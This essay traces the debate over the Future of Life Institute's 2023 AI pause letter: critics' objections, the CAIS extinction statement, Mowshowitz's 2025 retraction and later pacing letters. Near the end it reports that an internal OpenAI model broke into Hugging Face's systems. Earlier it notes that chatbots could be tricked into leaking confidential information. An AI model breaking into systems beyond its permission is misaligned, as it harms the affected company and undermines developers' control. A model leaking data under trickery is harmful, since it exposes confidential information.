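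Aaronson aimed his last question at people who had ridiculed GPT as a "stochastic parrot" and then signed a letter about its dangers. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he asked, wouldn't a smarter GPT-5 be safer? Mowshowitz could answer easily because he had never ridiculed GPT. But his answer shows only that his own reasons for wanting a pause were coherent. He could not answer for the signatories Aaronson was complaining about.

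### Crying wolf and consulting too few people

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI risk, worried that calling for a pause at that point was crying wolf and would interfere with later alarms. Mowshowitz reported this objection in one sentence and did not answer it.

Aschenbrenner's other writing from the same week helps explain the worry. In For Our Posterity's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he compared talking about AI risk to warning about Covid in February 2020, when almost nobody seemed to care. Within a couple of weeks, Americans went from dismissing the virus to locking down. He expected society to react strongly to AI too, once the danger was easier to see. Someone who believes this has little to gain from raising the alarm early and could lose credibility that will be useful later.

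In the review, Mowshowitz comes closest to an answer when he remarks that when it isn't too early, it is already too late. A commenter in the EA Forum thread asked how anyone would know when AI was close enough to the precipice for others to see it too. The commenter also argued that waiting would make the request harder to grant, because people who had grown used to the benefits of AI would resist slowing it down. These are good reasons to speak early, but doing so still has a downside if the public hears a warning and nothing happens.

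Mowshowitz thought GPT-5 would almost certainly not be an existential threat. If the labs ignored the letter and released a harmless GPT-5, many people would conclude that the alarm had been false. FLI could have reduced this risk by asking for preparations and saying plainly that the next model was probably safe, but it asked for an immediate halt. Planned Obsolescence saw a similar danger even if the labs complied, because people might decide that the pause had been "performative or meaningless" when the labs went straight back to work. This objection needed a reply more than any other Mowshowitz reported, because it concerns what the letter would do if it failed.

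Daniel Eth thought the letter was a mistake as executed, though he did not oppose it once it existed. He wanted FLI to have consulted more with effective altruists, many of whom worry about existential risk. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. He welcomed feedback but did not want to give a community a veto, especially one with a history of doing very little. Consultation might also take two months, a long time in a field he had been writing about for less than that. He said a draft would leak, opponents would attack it before it had any signatories, and the effort would fail.

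Mowshowitz was right about leaks, since someone shared even the embargoed letter early. But FLI had already shown the text to some experts in private, and it could have shown it to a few critics the same way, without a public forum. The commenter who objected to the government clause in the LessWrong thread would have signed a narrower letter that only argued for the pause, and a reviewer like that could have pointed out the problem quickly.

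### Present harms

Some critics thought FLI was worried about the wrong things. The linguist Emily Bender agreed with parts of the letter, but according to Meyer, she called it "unhinged" hype that helped AI companies sell their products. She wanted policymakers to look at how people use technology to concentrate power. She also said that the makers of ChatGPT could control it by not offering it to the public as an easily accessible source of false information. Mowshowitz answered sarcastically that her solution was for "some magical 'us'" to turn the thing off. This reply is rather weak, because a company can decide not to release a product, and his own case for a pause relied on companies being able to hold back.

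Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the fullest version of this objection in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. For each danger FLI named, they described a related harm that was already happening. FLI feared floods of propaganda, but they were more concerned about people trusting AI's mistakes, as when the news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 articles and found errors in 41 of them. FLI asked about automating all jobs, and they pointed to companies already using artists' work without payment. They also noted that people could already trick existing chatbots into leaking confidential information.

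Mowshowitz dismissed Narayanan's objection as a complaint that FLI had the wrong attitudes, which ignores its practical part. AI Snake Oil argued that containment cannot work for language models because they are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons and the knowledge is already widespread. A model based on Meta's LLaMA could run on an ordinary 2020 laptop. AI Snake Oil also argued that new abilities and risks were coming mainly from the software people connected to the models, so governments should regulate the applications through product safety and consumer protection.

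Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but saw it as a reason to limit training. Who is right depends largely on whether the next, larger models will be dangerous in ways that current ones are not. If they will be, consumer protection may come too late, but otherwise a limit on training addresses very little of the problem.

Mowshowitz cited Bender and Narayanan as evidence that few people concerned with near-term harms would accept FLI's peace offering. It did fail with those two prominent critics, but he overlooked evidence that it worked with others. Aaronson was confused because some signatories still played down GPT's abilities and ridiculed predictions of an AI apocalypse. Those people presumably signed because of the near-term harms, so the letter's mixture of concerns did win FLI some allies. It may also have lost some, since Mowshowitz himself agreed with the economist Adam Ozimek that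 a pause meant mostly to protect jobs would be a terrible proposal.

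## What followed, and why Mowshowitz withdrew the verdict

The six months ended in September 2023, and no lab had paused. Mowshowitz had expected that, so his verdict depended mostly on how the letter affected the public debate about AI.

### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, a project for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed the letter, less than two months after it came out. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly everyone at MIT who had signed early. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails and spoke with 21 signatories. The sample is small and biased, as they admitted, and it excludes anyone who read the letter and refused to sign. Those who replied may also have had stronger views than those who didn't.

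Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signatory expected one. Some disliked the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Many worried more about misinformation, fraud, job losses and careless engineering, and signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public.

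Some of the answers support Mowshowitz's reasoning. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought a pause was unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to join it. Mowshowitz considered this distrust the main barrier. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, believed the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious.

But Mowshowitz had also been glad that people were finally saying what they believed. If this sample is at all typical, many people signed a text they only partly believed. The signatures could create common knowledge that many experts were uneasy about AI, but nobody could tell from them how many of those experts wanted a pause.

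### The effect on the public debate

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had not expected an immediate pause either. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that many people had been anxious about AI but afraid of being branded Luddites. His main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He thought the letter had achieved this, citing Senate hearings, politicians who now felt comfortable asking about the subject, and a recent poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

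In March, FLI had mainly hoped for an agreement between the companies. But Tegmark probably did not invent his stated goal after it had been reached, since many of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed that spring gave similar reasons for signing.

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) also mentioned a stronger draft of the EU's AI law and emergency meetings at the White House. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had signed the letter, said he had wanted to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. He found the response astonishing. Gary Marcus was less impressed. He saw a lot of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws, and no major company had committed to being open about its training data.

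Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited FLI with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI. But Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that FLI had lost credibility with the developers it needed to persuade. He accused the people behind the letter of virtue signalling and said, "It hurts the cause." Hoffman had a commercial interest in continuing AI development, but Mowshowitz made much the same complaint two years later.

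Nobody can separate the letter's effects from those of other events in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before the letter. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AI needed government regulation. Senators would have had reason to question him without FLI's letter. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) called 2023 the year in which extinction risk "went mainstream", but they also noted that year's leap in AI capabilities.

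The letter probably made the debate louder and brought it on sooner. When Mowshowitz wrote his review, Fox News was already reporting that Democrats and Republicans were coming together around calls to regulate AI. It is unclear whether the same would have happened a month later without the letter.

### The CAIS statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause or any other specific measure.

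More than 350 people signed, including the heads of three leading labs (Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Musk and Wozniak did not, and neither did anyone from Meta. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which avoided FLI's trouble with false names.

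In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Fortune suggested that lab leaders supported the statement because they could sign it without limiting what their companies did next. Both explanations are probably true. The statement created common knowledge that the people building AI took the risk of extinction seriously, but it gave no lab any assurance that the others would hold back.

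### The retraction

Mowshowitz signed the CAIS statement, and he praised it in the October 2025 post in which he withdrew his verdict on the pause letter. He recalled that he had considered the letter deeply flawed and had declined to sign it, but that his quick reaction was to be happy it existed. "This was a mistake," he wrote. "I was wrong."

Mowshowitz said he had two reasons: the pause letter had weakened the impact of the CAIS statement, and for years people had used the letter "as a club" to browbeat or mock anyone who suggested that advanced AI might endanger humanity. They would claim that such a person must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now, which he said was usually untrue. He gave no examples of either effect. Both reasons concern how the letter changed the argument about AI, and he did not say whether he still thought a pause would have helped the labs coordinate.

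Mowshowitz also changed how he described the letter. In 2023 he told Tyler Cowen that FLI was not proposing a government programme. In 2025 he called the letter "absolutely, 100% a call for a widespread regime of prior restraint", meaning that developers would have to satisfy someone before they could build new models. The later description fits the letter's text better, but he did not remark on the difference.

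### Whether the letter weakened the CAIS statement

The press treated the CAIS statement as a follow-up to the pause letter. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) called it "yet another warning". The headline of Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that it might be more of the same hype. Fortune introduced it as another open letter and repeated one of the main criticisms of the first, that it drew attention away from existing harms.

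These few articles can't show how reporters would have received the statement if it had come first. Critics such as Emily Bender had objected to this kind of warning long before and would presumably have objected again. The comparison also helped the statement in one way, because *Fortune*'s article was about what was different this time, most obviously that lab leaders who had not signed the first letter signed the statement.

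A defender of the pause letter could go further and argue that it made the CAIS statement easier to sign. A sentence about priorities looks moderate next to a demand for an immediate halt, and the leaders who signed in May may have felt safer because thousands of people had already spoken up in March. This argument is as hard to prove as Mowshowitz's claim.

The CAIS statement's limited effect also has simpler explanations. It committed nobody to anything, and the companies kept competing. David Krueger, the AI researcher who initiated it, wished in March 2026 that the world had listened. In *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), he blamed the race between companies and did not mention the pause letter. Mowshowitz remarked in his retraction that many people had "gotten worse" on AI risk since 2023, and that it would be interesting to ask them to reaffirm the statement. If signatories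 changed their minds, or stopped saying what they thought, the statement would have lost force regardless of what FLI did.

### The letter as a club

The second reason is more convincing, though the evidence for it is also indirect. Hoffman's complaint shows that FLI had lost some goodwill among developers within six months because of the letter. The word "pause" is still contentious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, but in a second essay that November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

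That could be because the pause letter discredited the word, but going slower also really does differ from stopping. Leicht (2026) argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that a pause was always a questionable idea because development might later resume from a worse position, whereas pacing means choosing a speed. Matthew Barnett made a similar objection in 2023, and someone could hold it without having read FLI's letter.

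The letter's defenders could also reply that, without it, opponents would have found something else to use against AI safety advocates. Mowshowitz's own posts support this reply. In October 2025 he described people who try to turn AI safety into a partisan issue and "use everything as ammunition", and he did not think it reasonable to keep quiet because of them. One critic he discussed in that post, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, applied the label "Stop AI" to a new statement that was only about superintelligence.

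Still, people can refuse to be silenced without making their opponents' work easier. Once labs had trained stronger models without a catastrophe, anyone could cite the letter as a false alarm. Leopold Aschenbrenner had feared this in 2023, and Daniel Eth had called the letter, as executed, a mistake.

Mowshowitz's complaint that opponents attribute the wrong views to people also needs qualifying. In 2023 he wrote that he would be "thrilled" by a pause, so the accusation that people who warned about AI wanted one then was true of him. Some of them certainly want one now. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Krueger wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development.

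### Two statements he preferred

Mowshowitz did not conclude from his mistake that open letters were useless. He signed one the same month and endorsed another in July 2026.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Organised by | FLI | Employees of leading AI companies |
| Request | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | US support for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" |
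| Condition for lifting the restriction | "Broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" | None, because it imposes no restriction |
| Signatures when Mowshowitz wrote | 32,214 | 1,224 |

FLI defined superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The early signatories were politically diverse, including Bengio, Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Hardin's press release for FLI, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation.

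Mowshowitz liked that FLI was not asking anyone to stop building ordinary AI. He pointed out that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so if they were right, the statement would hardly affect development during that time. He valued it mainly as a way to create common knowledge that people opposed a rush to superintelligence.

FLI's proposed prohibition on superintelligence had some of the same flaws Mowshowitz had found in the pause letter. Its introduction lists economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties alongside extinction. The condition for lifting the prohibition is also a very heavy burden of proof, and one reader asked under Mowshowitz's post whether any technology had ever met it. But the burden applies only to superintelligence. In 2023 Mowshowitz had advised anyone who wanted a halt to say so directly, and this time FLI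 mostly did, by calling the measure a prohibition. Stuart Russell made this slightly less clear by saying in the press release that it was "not a ban" in the usual sense.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, called the statement counterproductive. He thought any real version of the policy would need a global organisation with dangerous powers. Mowshowitz replied that people can oppose a rush to superintelligence before they have settled how to prevent one. He had given Cowen much the same answer in 2023.

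Pacing the Frontier was more modest and won over some people FLI never had, including Ball, who by July 2026 worked at OpenAI. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His job had changed and AI had advanced, so the wording may not fully explain why he signed.

Nobody from OpenAI had signed the pause letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count of the signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026): 350 from OpenAI (3.3% of its employees), 546 from Anthropic (9.8%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). Senior people were more likely to sign, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request as companies. The total later reached 1,386, according to the letter's website. Like the biologists behind the recombinant DNA moratorium, the signatories were asking for restraint in their own field.

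John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs might need ways to coordinate. This common knowledge is more specific than what FLI's letter created in 2023, when most signatories were outsiders and many did not want the pause they were asking for.

Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years. He praised its organisers for asking only for preparation and for using the word "pacing", which he contrasted with "pause, slowdown or shutdown". He doesn't mention FLI's pause letter in the post, but that letter had asked for more than preparation and had used the word "pause".

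He also praised the organisers for deliberately leaving the existential danger vague, a third choice that is harder to reconcile with his views in 2023. Nate Soares complained that they were playing the danger down and proposed saying that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost too many signatures. He had valued plain speaking for its own sake in 2023, but by 2026 he would accept less of it in return for the support of people inside the labs.

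Leicht warned that because nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, opponents would accuse its supporters of wanting things they did not want. Mowshowitz saw some of this immediately, when critics ignored the difference between preparing for a slowdown and demanding one. He had blamed the pause letter for the same kind of confusion.

### Preparing early, slowing down later

In July 2026 Mowshowitz made almost the same argument for starting early. He wrote that the time for intervention might come soon, and that there would be no time to prepare once it did. In 2023 he had expected the pause itself to serve as practice, but now he wanted governments and companies to develop the diplomacy, technical tools and monitoring that a slowdown would require.

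Until that month, he would have opposed forcing the labs to slow down for its own sake, because the available tools were poor and it would have been premature. He did support stricter testing, and he would have required any lab that failed the tests to pause its own training until it could pass. Unlike FLI's pause, this one would have a stated reason to begin and a condition for ending.

Then an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI in particular might need to halt work to fix severe problems with its models' behaviour. Altman said it had partly done so. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic and the others should check whether they needed to do the same. He did not call for a mandatory halt across the industry, but he believed AI development was at or near a critical point.

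By December 2026 Mowshowitz was discussing legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Amodei's proposals, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He agreed that federal law should let states regulate the most advanced AI more strictly, that legal liability was necessary but not sufficient, and that America's lead over China was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But he considered even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". In 2023 he had passed over FLI's request for regulators and outside audits as "standard boiler plate".
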